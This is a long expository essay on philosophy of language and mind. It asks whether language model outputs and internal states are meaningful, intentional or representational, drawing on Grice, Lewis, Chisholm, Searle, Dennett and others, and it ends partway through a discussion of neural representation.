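# Whether "meaningful", "intentional" and "representational" mean the same when applied to language models

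## The question, and the terms it turns on

A large language model, such as the ones inside ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text by estimating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. The text is fluent and often informative, and philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about how to understand it. Some ask whether the words a model produces are *meaningful*. Some ask whether anything in the model is *intentional*, which in philosophy means being about something, as a thought about Paris is about Paris, rather than being done on purpose. Others ask whether the model is *representational*, meaning that something in it stands for the world, accurately or inaccurately, as a map stands for a coast. Writers often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

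Jumbly Grindrod, a philosopher at the University of Reading, asks in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) whether the text that language models generate is an instance of meaningful language use. In a footnote, he says he will treat "meaningful", "intentional" and "representational" as synonymous for the purposes of the paper, but grants that there are sometimes good reasons to keep the words apart. His example is expressivism, the view that some sentences get their meaning from an attitude they express rather than a fact they represent. If expressivists are right about moral sentences, say, then a sentence can be meaningful without being representational. Grindrod sets such conceptions aside because they "are not the concern of this paper".

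Authors may use words as they like if they warn the reader, so the footnote isn't false. But it can still mislead if evidence about one of the terms is used to support a conclusion about another. How much it misleads depends on what "synonymous" means there.

### What "synonymous" could claim

The strongest claim is that the three words express a single concept, as "sofa" and "couch" do. On this view, someone who accepts that a sentence is meaningful but wonders whether it is representational doesn't understand one of the words.

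A weaker claim is that the concepts necessarily apply to the same things, even if the concepts themselves are not the same. An example from the philosopher David Lewis's *General Semantics* (1970) illustrates the difference between this claim and the stronger one. Lewis defined the *intension* of a sentence (a technical term unrelated to intentions) as a function that takes a possible state of the world, a time, a place, a speaker and a few similar items, and returns true or false. "Every pig is a pig" and "Either it is raining or it is not" are true whatever the inputs, so they have the same intension. But Lewis remarked that it would be absurd to say that all tautologies have the same meaning. If "meaningful" and "representational" are related in this way, then proving that something is one also proves that it is the other. But someone has to establish that link by argument, because understanding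 the words is not enough to show it.

The weakest claim is that the three words happen to apply to the same things in language models. Similarly, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" pick out the same animals among vertebrates, though neither description logically implies the other. A zoologist who only wants to count the animals can ignore the difference in meaning.

Grindrod can need only the modest claim. He does not accuse expressivists of misunderstanding the word "meaningful", so he can hardly think that the three words express one concept. The three properties also don't necessarily coincide if a language could work as expressivists describe. But the modest claim is about language models, so it needs support from facts about them. A chatbot will produce "cruelty is wrong" as readily as "water boils at 100 degrees", so the sentences that expressivists care about appear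 in the domain where Grindrod sets their view aside. The coincidence could also fail if an output were meaningful although nothing inside the model represented its subject, or if an internal state represented something that no output mentions.

Grindrod's argument does not depend much on the shortcut. He distinguishes throughout between mental intentionality, the aboutness of thoughts and perceptions, and linguistic intentionality, the aboutness of words, and he argues that a model without mental intentionality can still produce meaningful text. He therefore uses the qualifiers "mental" and "linguistic" to draw the distinction he gives up among the three adjectives. Readers who adopt the footnote's usage without these qualifiers risk losing that distinction.

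### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network: layers of simple units joined by connections, each connection having a numerical weight. A unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by the weights, puts the sum through a fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. Text enters the network as *tokens*, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens that came before:

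P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

For example, a trained model might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". Multiplying the probabilities it gives each successive token in a text yields a probability for the whole text. To generate text, the program adds a likely token, feeds the longer text back into the network and repeats.

Between input and output the network works on *vectors*, lists of numbers, one for each token. Older systems gave each word a single vector wherever it occurred, so that "bank", in Grindrod's example, had the same vector in a sentence about rivers and in a sentence about money. The transformer, the design behind the leading models of today, adjusts each vector to its context by a procedure called attention. In simplified form it works like this. From the vector of each token the network computes three further vectors, a query *q*, a key *k*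 and a value *v*. The relevance of token *j* to token *i* is the dot product of *qᵢ* and *kⱼ*, a single number that measures how well the two vectors match. A further function turns these scores into weights *wᵢⱼ* that add up to 1. The new vector for token *i* is then the weighted sum

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information from "class" into the vector for "it". A model repeats this operation many times, in parallel and in successive layers. Researchers examine the resulting patterns of numbers, called *activations* or internal states, when they ask whether a model represents anything.

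The weights come from training, which has two stages. In *pre-training*, developers run the network on a body of text, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error in predicting the next token. The result, a base model, continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In *post-training*, developers train it further on examples of prompts with good responses, on human rankings of its answers, or on rewards for completing tasks.

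Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer from this that a language model only predicts tokens and that talk of meaning or representation is therefore idle. They object that post-training adjusts the network for purposes other than prediction, and that the objective that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. Evolution favours reproduction, for example, but knowing this doesn't explain how an eye works. Their reply removes a quick argument against meaning and representation in language models, but it doesn't show that the models have either. Showing that would require looking at what goes on in trained models, and a theory of what would count as meaning or representation.

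### What the three words apply to

Suppose a woman has told a chatbot where she put various things before a move, and she later asks it where the keys are. The chatbot outputs, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." At least four things in this example could be the *bearer* of meaning, intentionality or representation, that is, the thing that has it.

"Meaningful" can describe the word types or the output on this one occasion, the string on her screen. "Keys" is an English word and has its meaning whoever writes it, so that meaning doesn't depend on this chatbot. If the string is meaningful in the way an ordinary answer is, it is about her keys and her table, and it is true or false depending on where the keys are. The dictionary meanings of the words aren't enough for this, because the phrase "the keys" doesn't refer to any particular keys until somebody or something uses it on an occasion.

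The model computes a high probability for "are" from an internal state, a pattern of activations. A system that went by the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", would output "is". Millière and Buckner report experiments in which models give the correct verb a higher probability in sentences of this kind, and others in which erasing information about grammatical number from the activations impaired agreement. It is natural to describe such a state as representing that the subject is plural. That content is a fact about the phrase, not about keys, and would be the same if the sentence concerned the doors to the cabinet.

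The remaining bearer is the whole model. We can ask whether it believes that the keys are on the table, and whether it is telling the woman so. "Intentional" most naturally describes the whole model, because beliefs and aims are the standard cases of aboutness, and they belong to a thinker, not to a word or a layer of a network. "Meaningful" most naturally describes words and outputs, and "representational" describes internal states. These are only habits of speech, and philosophers do speak of the intentionality of sentences, as Grindrod does in his title.

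The habits can lead to a bad inference. A researcher finds a state that represents PLURAL, a journalist reports that the model represents the sentence's subject, and a reader concludes that the model's words are about the keys. The bearer of the content has changed from a state to the model to its words, and the content has changed from a grammatical feature to physical keys. Anyone who treats the adjectives as synonyms will find it hard to see where the argument went wrong. Millière and Buckner, by contrast, discuss the meaning of outputs, the representations inside models and the attribution of beliefs separately, and bring different evidence to each.

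### Natural and non-natural meaning

"Meaningful" needs separate treatment because "mean" has more than one use. The classic account is *Meaning* (1957), by the Oxford philosopher Paul Grice, which contrasts "Those spots mean measles" with "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full". Grice called the meaning of the spots *natural* and the meaning of the rings *non-natural*, and he gave several tests that separate them. Nobody can say that the spots meant measles but the patient did not have measles, whereas the rings can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake. It follows from the rings, but not from the spots, that somebody (the conductor) meant or should have meant something by them. What the rings mean can be put in quotation marks, as "the bus is full", but the spots do not mean "he has measles" in this way. Finally, "the fact that he has those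 spots means that he has measles" is a fair paraphrase in the medical case, and the bell case has no counterpart.

Natural meaning is easy to find in a language model. If a model gives an extremely high probability to the exact wording of an obscure letter, that may well mean that the letter was in its training data, much as a footprint means that someone walked by. It doesn't imply that the model was trying to communicate this. Similarly, if an activation pattern occurs whenever the subject of a sentence is plural, that regularity alone gives the pattern natural meaning at most. Natural meaning cannot be incorrect, whereas Millière and Buckner insist that a genuine representation must be capable of being incorrect.

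Some cases seem to fall on both sides of Grice's line. *Natural meaning for natural language*, a 2010 journal article, argues that instruments which display information in conventional symbols or in language at least blur it. Take, for example, a dashboard that lights up the words "LOW FUEL". While the sensor works, the light is a natural sign of an almost empty tank. When the sensor jams, the light is no longer a sign of anything about the tank, but the words still mean what they did and are now false. The light has both kinds of meaning, which is a reason to keep the distinction and to expect both kinds in a machine that produces sentences.

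Grice also rejected a theory of C. L. Stevenson's that bears on any attempt to derive meaning from statistics. On that theory, a sign means something if, through conditioning, it tends to arise from a certain attitude in speakers and to produce that attitude in hearers. Grice objects that people tend to put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and onlookers tend to conclude that they are going to one, but putting on the coat does not mean, in the non-natural sense, that the wearer is going to a dance. He also raises a difficulty that Stevenson himself had seen. Being told that Jones is an athlete tends to make people believe that Jones is tall, but "Jones is tall" is not part of what "Jones is an athlete" means. A corpus of text contains associations that belong to the meaning of "athlete" and others that reflect what athletes are usually like, and frequency alone is not enough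 to tell them apart.

### What speakers mean and what words mean

Grice first considers the proposal that a person means something by an act if he intends it to make an audience believe that thing, and then revises it twice. A man who leaves B's handkerchief at a murder scene to make the detective suspect B does not thereby mean that B is the murderer. So Grice requires that the speaker also intend the audience to recognise his intention. Herod meets both conditions when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, because he wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he wants this. But he shows her that John is dead rather than telling her, so the two conditions are not enough for meaning.

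Grice uses two cases to show what is missing. One man shows Mr X a photograph of somebody being unduly familiar with Mrs X, and another draws him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing informs him only if he thinks the man who drew it was trying to inform him, not doodling. So in the full account, a speaker means something by an utterance when he intends it to produce a belief or some other response in an audience, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. Grice adds that this recognition must give the audience a reason for the response, not merely cause it.

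This is *speaker meaning*, and a language model has it only if it has intentions about what its readers will believe and how they will come to believe it. *Conventional meaning* is what an expression means in a public language, whoever uses it. Grice notes that a speaker can mean something other than what the sign standardly means. He was inclined to think that the standard meaning of a sign ultimately depends on what its users mean by it on particular occasions, though he knew this was controversial.

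Grice's most relevant example is the traffic light. The change to red means that the traffic is to stop, but it would be very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the local authority, meant this by the change. Grice still thought there was some sort of reference to somebody's intentions. The light's signals have non-natural meaning even though the light has no plans. A chatbot may also have no plans, but engineers assigned a meaning to each of the light's few signals in advance, and nobody has done that for each sentence a chatbot may compose.

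Grice also observed that listeners assume a speaker intends what his words normally convey, unless they have good reason to think otherwise. That assumption is sensible between people. Readers of a chatbot's answers are likely to make it out of habit, but how easily they do so is not evidence that there is an intention behind the words.

### Semantics and metasemantics

*Semantics* is the study of what a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" means, and *metasemantics* is the study of what makes it mean that. Lewis distinguished describing possible languages as abstract systems that associate symbols with aspects of the world from describing the psychological and social facts that make one of those systems the language of a person or a population. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics," he wrote. Grindrod reports that Robert Stalnaker draws the same distinction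 between *descriptive* semantics, which assigns meanings to expressions, and *foundational* semantics, which concerns the facts that give rise to meaningful expressions.

Lewis returned to the relation between the two topics in a later paper, "Languages and Language". On his view, a language is a function from sentences to meanings, and there are endlessly many of these abstract objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* explains that a community comes to have one of these languages when its members adopt the function as a convention that governs their thoughts and actions. A convention in this sense is an arbitrary practice that benefits everyone by solving a coordination problem, as when all drivers keep to the left.

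Disputes about chatbots are usually metasemantic. They concern what could give a chatbot's words the meaning an English speaker finds in them, and rarely the semantic question of what that meaning is. Candidates include the conventions of English speakers, a speaker's intentions, the history of the model's training and the states inside the network. On Lewis's account, the deciding facts are about a population, which leaves open whether a program that is not party to the population's convention can still produce sentences of its language. Grindrod, drawing on Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, makes the related point that if meaning depends partly on things outside the system that produces the words, inspecting the system's inner workings may not settle whether its words have meaning.

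Lewis's semantics also helps to explain why the three adjectives can look like synonyms. He held that the meaning of a sentence must at least settle when the sentence would be true and when it would be false. He was objecting to linguists who interpreted English sentences by translating them into "semantic markers", the symbols of an artificial language. He argued that a person could know the translation without knowing when the sentence would be true. On his view, a meaningful sentence represents a way the world might be, so "meaningful" and "representational" are close in meaning. But this is a substantial theory of meaning, and expressivists, among others, dispute it.

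### The ant and the parrot

The best-known case of a mark that looks as if it represents something comes from Hilary Putnam. In *Brains in a vat*, Putnam (1981) imagines an ant that crawls over sand and by chance traces a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. He expects most people to say, on reflection, that the ant has not drawn a picture of Churchill. Grindrod opens his paper with a version in which the line has the exact shape of the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned". The ant has not used that sentence meaningfully, and neither has a parrot trained to reproduce its sounds, an example Grindrod takes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller.

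The line in the sand has the shape of an English sentence with a conventional meaning, so a passer-by can read it and learn what would make it true. But nobody has used it to say anything. Someone who calls the line meaningful may be thinking of the sentence type, and someone who denies that it is meaningful may be thinking of the sentence's production on this occasion, so they need not disagree. The same goes for a chatbot's output. Its words are indisputably English, but that settles very little, because Grindrod's question concerns the production of those words on an occasion.

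Putnam notes that the ant has never seen Churchill, or even a picture of him, and did not intend to depict him. Because the ant lacks both a connection to Churchill and an intention to depict him, the example does not show which lack keeps the line from being a picture. The parrot's sounds descend from speakers who did use the sentence, but if the usual verdict on the parrot is right, that kind of descent is not enough. A language model has a much stronger connection to its subject. Its output about Nero depends on a vast amount of text by people who were writing about Nero, and it is no accident that its words match English sentences. Whether it intends anything by them is disputed. To class a language model with the ant or with ordinary speakers, one therefore has to decide whether a connection to the subject, an intention to speak of it, or both together make the difference.

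## Intentionality: being about something

The word *intentionality* comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow that one can aim at different targets. Philosophers therefore also call aboutness *directedness*. To tell whether anything in a language model has it, we need criteria, and most philosophers start from those of Franz Brentano and Roderick Chisholm.

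### Brentano's and Chisholm's marks

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Brentano proposed that "the intentional (or mental) inexistence of an object" separates the subject matter of psychology from that of physics. When people love, they love something, and when they judge, they affirm or deny something, whereas a colour or a sound has no object in this sense. Brentano held that every mental phenomenon has this feature and that nothing physical does.

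In *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, Tim Crane argues that by "inexistence" Brentano meant in 1874 that the object exists *in* the mental act, though many philosophers have taken the word to mean non-existence. Brentano then thought that science studies only appearances, so Paris and Pegasus had the same status as objects of thought, and Pegasus posed no special problem. By 1911, when he reissued part of his 1874 book with an appendix, he had come to think that our thoughts concern things and not appearances in the mind. This made it hard to explain how thought relates to its objects. If one house is larger than another, both houses must exist, but a person can think of a centaur although there are no centaurs. Brentano suggested that thinking is only "quasi-relational", but Crane remarks that this does little more than draw attention to the problem.

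Chisholm's contribution was to turn Brentano's idea into tests on the sentences we use to report mental states. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), gives three marks, any one of which makes a simple sentence intentional:

- *The object need not exist.* "Diogenes looked for an honest man" does not imply that there are honest men or that there are none, and neither does its denial. "Diogenes sits in his tub" implies that there is a tub.
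- *The clause need not be true.* "James believes there are tigers in India" does not imply that there are tigers in India or that there are not, and again the same goes for its denial.
- *The description matters.* In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but it does not follow that people knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

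Nobody can know a falsehood, so reports of knowledge fail Chisholm's mark about truth, and he needed the mark about descriptions to cover them. The mark about descriptions also captures what philosophers call *aspect*, the particular way in which we think of a thing. Suppose the keys to the cabinet are also the oldest keys in the house. Someone can believe that the keys to the cabinet are on the table without believing that the oldest keys in the house are there. By contrast, if an electronic tag reader beeps when the keys to the cabinet are near, it also beeps when the oldest keys in the house are near.

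Chisholm then restated Brentano's thesis. He claimed that we can describe everything merely physical without intentional sentences, but that to describe belief or desire we need either such sentences or a special vocabulary with no other use. People say that a cash register "knows that 7 and 5 are 12", but Chisholm replaced this with the conditional that if you press the keys for 7 and 5, the register yields a slip marked 12. He thought that nobody could do the same for a person's belief. That is a claim that every translation so far has failed, and someone could still produce a better one.

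### Three look-alikes

"Intentional" usually means *deliberate*. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Intentionality*, Jeremy Bentham used "intentionality" in connection with this sense before Edmund Husserl reintroduced the word for Brentano's idea. A woman who spills her coffee by accident does not spill it intentionally. Her belief that the coffee is hot is still an intentional state because it is about the coffee, even though she never decided to have it.

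An *intention* is a plan or aim, which is only one kind of intentional state. The intention to buy milk is intentional because it is about buying milk, and a belief about milk is intentional for the same reason, even though it is not a plan.

*Intensional*, with an s, describes language. A sentence is intensional if replacing one expression with another for the same thing can turn it from true to false. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, writes "S-intensional" for sentences and "T-intentional" for states because the words sound alike. Chisholm's mark about descriptions tests for intensionality and is an imperfect guide to intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives counterexamples in both directions. "It is a law of nature that all Ps are Q" can become false when we put R for Q, even if everything that is Q happens to be R, yet a law of nature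 is not about anything. Conversely, anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary saw Émile Ajar, because Ajar was Gary under another name. Seeing him seems to be directed at him, but we can report it using either name.

The confusion with deliberate action appears in a discussion of Grindrod's paper. Grindrod applies Ruth Millikan's theory that words get their content from the functions they have acquired through their history. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) correctly gloss "intentionality" as "referring to something". They then object that even if the theory is true and applies to language models, it leaves open "whether LLMs perform the mapping intentionally", and so cannot justify attributing mental properties to them. The mapping links a model's internal states to states of affairs in the world.

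In a sentence about performing something, "intentionally" naturally means "on purpose". But whether a system performs a mapping on purpose has little to do with whether the result is about anything. A woman's visual system works out the shape of a table from patterns of light without any purpose on her part, and she still sees a table. Freire and colleagues may instead mean "with mental intentionality". If so, they are right that Grindrod has not shown that models have it, but he set out to show that text can be meaningful without it. They conclude that there is no strong evidence that such systems have "the intentionality or the forms of agency" people attribute to them. A reader could easily take this to cover whether a model's words are about anything, which their objection does not address.

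### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

Sentences are also about things, which looks like a counterexample to Brentano's claim that only the mental is intentional. The usual answer is that sentences get their aboutness from the people who use them. Chisholm says the German word *Einhorn* designates unicorns only because German speakers use it that way. He quotes John Hospers's comparison of a sentence's meaning to moonlight, which would not exist without the sun.

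John Searle drew the distinction with three examples in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). A thirsty man's desire for a drink has *intrinsic* intentionality, which other philosophers call *original*, because it is about drinking whatever anyone else thinks. The French sentence "J'ai grand soif" has *derived* intentionality, because French speakers use it to say that they are very thirsty. A gardener may call a dry lawn thirsty. Searle called this *as-if* intentionality and stressed that it is not a kind of intentionality, since the lawn wants nothing and the gardener is speaking figuratively.

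In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) uses the distinction to argue that language models are not morally responsible for what they produce. His example of derived intentionality is a thermometer that displays 22°C. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake the way a person does when they wrongly think there is a dog in the yard. Keshet considers language models to be like the thermometer, partly because training captures statistical regularities in language and partly because a text-only model relates tokens only to other tokens.

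However, he defines a state as intrinsically intentional only if it is meaningful *for the subject* that has it. Someone could grant that nothing is meaningful for a language model in this sense and still ask whether its internal states have contents that nobody gave them. Engineers chose the thermometer's scale, but nobody chose what each pattern of activations in a language model would stand for, if it stands for anything, so researchers have to find out by experiment. It is therefore natural to call the intentionality of the model's English sentences "derived", but much less obvious that the term fits its internal states.

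One might instead explain thoughts in terms of words. A. J. Ayer suggested that thinking of a unicorn partly consists in being disposed to use symbols that designate unicorns. He then needs an account of "designate" that does not mention thoughts, and Chisholm considers one based on a proposal of Rudolf Carnap's. On this account, a speaker's word applies to anything that meets the conditions under which the speaker is willing to call a thing by that word. But suppose Karl, a German speaker, mistakes a fox for a dog and calls it "Hund". The definition then implies that his word for dogs applies to the fox.

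Defining the word by what Karl usually does fails if this is the only fox he ever meets, because foxes then won't fit his word *Fuchs*. The definition could instead refer to the condition Karl *believes* the thing fulfils, but that brings back the belief the account was supposed to explain. Chisholm's objection is strong against defining meaning by a single speaker's dispositions, but weaker against theories that appeal to other speakers or to the history of the word, because these can count Karl's "Hund" as an error without appealing to his beliefs.

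### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English and boxes of Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, and the rules are so good that his answers could have come from a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle later set out the argument in premises:

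1. Programs are formal. They specify operations on symbols by the symbols' form, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have contents: thoughts are about things.
3. Formal operations are not by themselves sufficient for contents.
4. Therefore, running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

The room is meant to support premise 3, and critics have mostly argued that it fails to. Some say the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still would not understand Chinese. His critics can reply that he would then be running a second system whose understanding he does not share. Each side is then relying on an intuition that the other disputes. Another proposal is to put the program in a robot with cameras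 and limbs. Searle says the camera signals would only give him more symbols to handle, but he is assuming that a causal connection between a symbol and what it stands for adds nothing to the symbol's content.

The conclusion is also narrower than people often take it to be. Searle denied that running the right program could be enough for thinking, but he accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. A computer that runs a program also has other properties, such as a history and causal relations to its surroundings. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, therefore restricts the argument to systems that operate entirely by formal procedures, and notes that Searle's view of language gives an important place to social convention. Anyone who applies the argument to a language model has to show that nothing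 outside the formal procedure matters, including the fact that people wrote its training text about the world they lived in.

Even if Searle's Chinese room argument succeeds, the slips of paper that come out of the room contain good Chinese sentences. A reader outside can understand them and find out whether they are true. She could accept that the room doesn't understand the sentences and still hold that they mean something.

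### Dennett's vending machine

Daniel Dennett thought that no intentionality is original, not even ours. *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) describes a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. When a coin of the right size, weight and material goes in, the machine enters a state Dennett calls Q. We would naturally say that Q means a quarter has arrived, and that the machine makes an error when a metal slug with the same properties produces Q. The machine is then shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin is similar enough to produce Q too. If the new owners picked the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, we would naturally say that Q now means a quarter-balboa has arrived, and that an American quarter would cause an error, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

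Everyone can agree that Q has only derived intentionality. Dennett asks why a human being should be different. He imagines a person who wants to survive until the twenty-fifth century, and so has their body frozen and builds a robot to protect it. The robot will have to find energy, avoid dangers and make deals with other robots that its builder cannot foresee. A believer in original intentionality will say that the robot's aims derive from its builder's, however clever the robot is. But according to Richard Dawkins, living things are survival machines for their genes, so our relation to natural selection is like the robot's relation to its builder. Dennett concludes that our intentionality is derived too, and that where the facts about what a state is for do not settle its content, nothing else does, in us or in the vending machine.

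The best reply is that "derived" changes meaning partway through the argument. A French sentence gets its content from the thoughts of French speakers. Natural selection has no thoughts, so even if a frog's or a person's states have contents because of evolution, they do not get those contents from anyone's thoughts, and that was all "original" had to mean. Dennett could accept this and still insist that original intentionality in this thin sense has no special inner source that a machine must lack.

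If original intentionality can come from selection without a mind behind it, the fact that people built a language model does not settle whether its contents are derived. Training resembles engineering because developers choose the data and the objective, but it also resembles evolution because an automatic procedure fixes the particular internal states that result. Anyone who claims that all of the model's contents are derived would have to show that the developers' purposes determine the contents of those states, not just how the finished product is used.

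### Whether aboutness requires consciousness

Other philosophers agree with Searle that intentionality has a special source, but they think the source is consciousness. They call their view *phenomenal intentionality*, where "phenomenal" refers to what an experience is like. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued for it in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality* (2002). Suppose a brain in a vat has experiences exactly like yours from the inside. When you seem to see a red cup on a table, so does the brain, and its experience presents things as being a certain way even if there is no cup. Horgan and Tienson think that what the experience is like is enough to give it this content. They grant that referring to a *particular* cup also requires the right connection to that cup.

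Uriah Kriegel, in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), and Angela Mendelovici, in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), also hold that all original intentionality comes from conscious experience. The hardest cases for this view are beliefs that the believer isn't thinking about. For example, a sleeping woman can believe that Paris is in France without having any conscious experience of believing it. Kriegel answers that unconscious states have their contents because an ideal interpreter would ascribe those contents to them. Mendelovici says instead that we derivatively represent some contents by ascribing them to ourselves.

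If phenomenal intentionality is right, a system without consciousness has no original intentionality, however well it performs. Its words may still be meaningful. Travellers can use a printed timetable to find out when a train leaves, though the timetable is not conscious. The theory also can't settle whether language models have original intentionality without a further premise about whether they are conscious. Freire and colleagues report that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 82.42% rejected or leaned against the view that current AI systems are conscious, and 3.39% accepted or leaned towards it. Those systems were much less capable than today's, and the survey is better evidence of what philosophers believed than of whether the systems were conscious.

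Krzanowski argues that neither consciousness nor goal-directedness guarantees semantic intentionality, by which he means having states that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself. In his example, a conscious man copies Egyptian hieroglyphs, aiming for accuracy, without knowing what they mean. The example shows that a conscious producer of signs need not understand them. But the copier sees the shapes in front of him and may misjudge the length of a line, so he has many states that can be correct or incorrect. Horgan and Tienson can say that he has intentionality and lacks only a knowledge of Egyptian.

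### Whether aboutness requires representation

Grindrod's footnote treats "intentional" and "representational" as synonyms, and so far the difference has hardly mattered. But several philosophers think something can be intentional, or directed at an object, without representing it, which would require having a content that could be inaccurate.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make this claim about simple minds in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). A frog that snaps at a fly responds to it in a way shaped by its ancestors' dealings with flies. The response has a target, they say, but nothing in the frog is true or false of that target. Tyler Burge's criticism of Millikan, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes room for such a view. Burge argues that fulfilling a biological function is a practical success, and that it is a mistake to equate this with truth or accuracy. A frog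 that swallows a lead pellet has failed to eat, but we need a further argument to show that it has misrepresented something.

Defenders of representation can answer that the frog strikes at the fly and the pellet in the same way because an internal state stands for food in both cases. They can also ask what distinguishes the frog from a heart, which has the function of pumping blood but is not about blood. Hutto and Myin can reply that the frog responds flexibly to its surroundings. Diogenes is much harder for their account to explain, since he may be looking for an honest man even if there has never been one. They allow for this because they think creatures that share a language do have thoughts with content. So the frog may show that something can be intentional without being representational, but sentences and the thoughts they express don't provide a similar case.

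*Naive realists* about perception, such as John Campbell and Bill Brewer, have a different reason for separating the two. They hold that seeing a table is a relation between the perceiver and the table itself. Such a relation either holds or does not, and it cannot be inaccurate, so seeing is directed at its object without representing it. The standard objection is that this does not explain hallucination. Macbeth seems to see a dagger, but there is no dagger for him to be related to. Naive realists usually reply that a hallucination is a different kind of state from a perception, even if the subject cannot tell them apart.

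They may be right, but seeing as they describe it lacks two of the marks of intentionality. Its object has to exist, and anyone who sees Gary also sees Ajar. One can therefore accept naive realism and deny that plain seeing is intentional, a response the Stanford entry considers. On the naive realist view, seeing is a case of intentionality without representation only if directedness alone is enough for intentionality.

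Martin and Pfeifer (1986), in *Intentionality and the non-psychological*, argue that the usual accounts of intentionality fail to distinguish it from the dispositions of inorganic objects, and conclude that we need a better account. Place concludes instead that if the marks define intentionality, then it belongs to dispositions in general, and Brentano was wrong to reserve it for the mental.

Place tests the marks on two sentences, "Joe wants to eat an apple" and "The pane of glass is liable to break". Joe may never eat an apple, and the glass may never break. Joe's desire and the glass's brittleness are both directed at an event, because we cannot say what either state is without mentioning the event. Both also leave the event indeterminate. The glass's brittleness does not specify when it would break or into how many pieces, just as Joe need not want an apple of any particular size. Only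 the mark about descriptions separates the two. Joe may want to eat the red apple on the left without wanting to eat the apple Jane picked, even if they are the same apple. Place tried to construct a parallel case for the glass but gave up when the philosopher Mark Sainsbury convinced him that none of his attempts worked.

George Molnar, in *Powers* (2003), also held that physical powers are directed at their manifestations, and he called this physical intentionality. Mumford (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical*, objects that such talk suggests panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere, and argues that a functionalist account of dispositions has the same advantages without that danger. One could also treat the glass as Chisholm treated the cash register and say only that it would break if something hit it. Martin, however, devised a counterexample to such translations. A device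 attached to a dead electrical wire makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Before any contact the wire is not live, even though current would flow if a conductor touched it.

A better reply to Place starts from his own result that the glass lacks aspect. We need aspect to distinguish thinking of the keys to the cabinet from thinking of the oldest keys in the house. Requiring it raises a problem, though, because Place notes that the test about descriptions also excludes animals and infants, which seem to want things. But the states also differ in what they are directed at. A glass's brittleness is directed at the breaking of that same glass, whereas Joe can think about an apple he will never touch. A language model has countless dispositions, such as the disposition to output "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". In Place's sense, this disposition is directed at the output of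 "are", but that does not make it directed at any keys. To find something in the model that is directed at keys, we would have to look for a state that stands for them.

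## Representation: standing for something, rightly or wrongly

A state that stood for the keys would be a *representation* of them. Millière and Buckner note that machine learning researchers often apply that word to any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input or mediates between layers. Philosophers usually require more, mostly because they think it must be possible for a representation to be wrong.

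### Vehicle, content, target and user

Suppose a sailor uses a chart to steer into Calais harbour. The ink and paper are the *vehicle*, the physical thing that carries the content. The *content* is the way the chart depicts a harbour as being, for example with a sandbank west of the entrance. The *target* is whatever the sailor applies the chart to, in this case the harbour in front of her, and the sailor is the *user*. A user need not be a person. When one part of a brain acts on a state of another part, the part that acts is the user.

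Robert Cummins, in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), insisted on distinguishing a representation's content from its target. If a sailor heading for Calais takes out a chart of Dover by mistake, she may run aground even though the chart is perfectly accurate about Dover. The error is a mismatch between the chart's content, Dover, and her target, Calais. An old chart of Calais can also mislead her if a sandbank has moved since the survey. That chart is now wrong because it still depicts the sandbank as lying west of the entrance. If its content had changed when the sandbank moved, the chart would still be accurate.

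### Why correlation is not enough

The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, because many trees add one ring a year. After an interrupted growing season, a tree may add two, and a forester who counts the rings will then overestimate its age. The mistake is the forester's, because the rings only reflect how the tree grew. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, give tree rings and smoke as examples of natural signs. Such signs have only what Grice called natural meaning, so they cannot misrepresent.

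A stronger correlation does not turn a natural sign into a representation. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define the *sensitivity* of a neural response *r* to a feature *s* as

I(s; r) / H(s)

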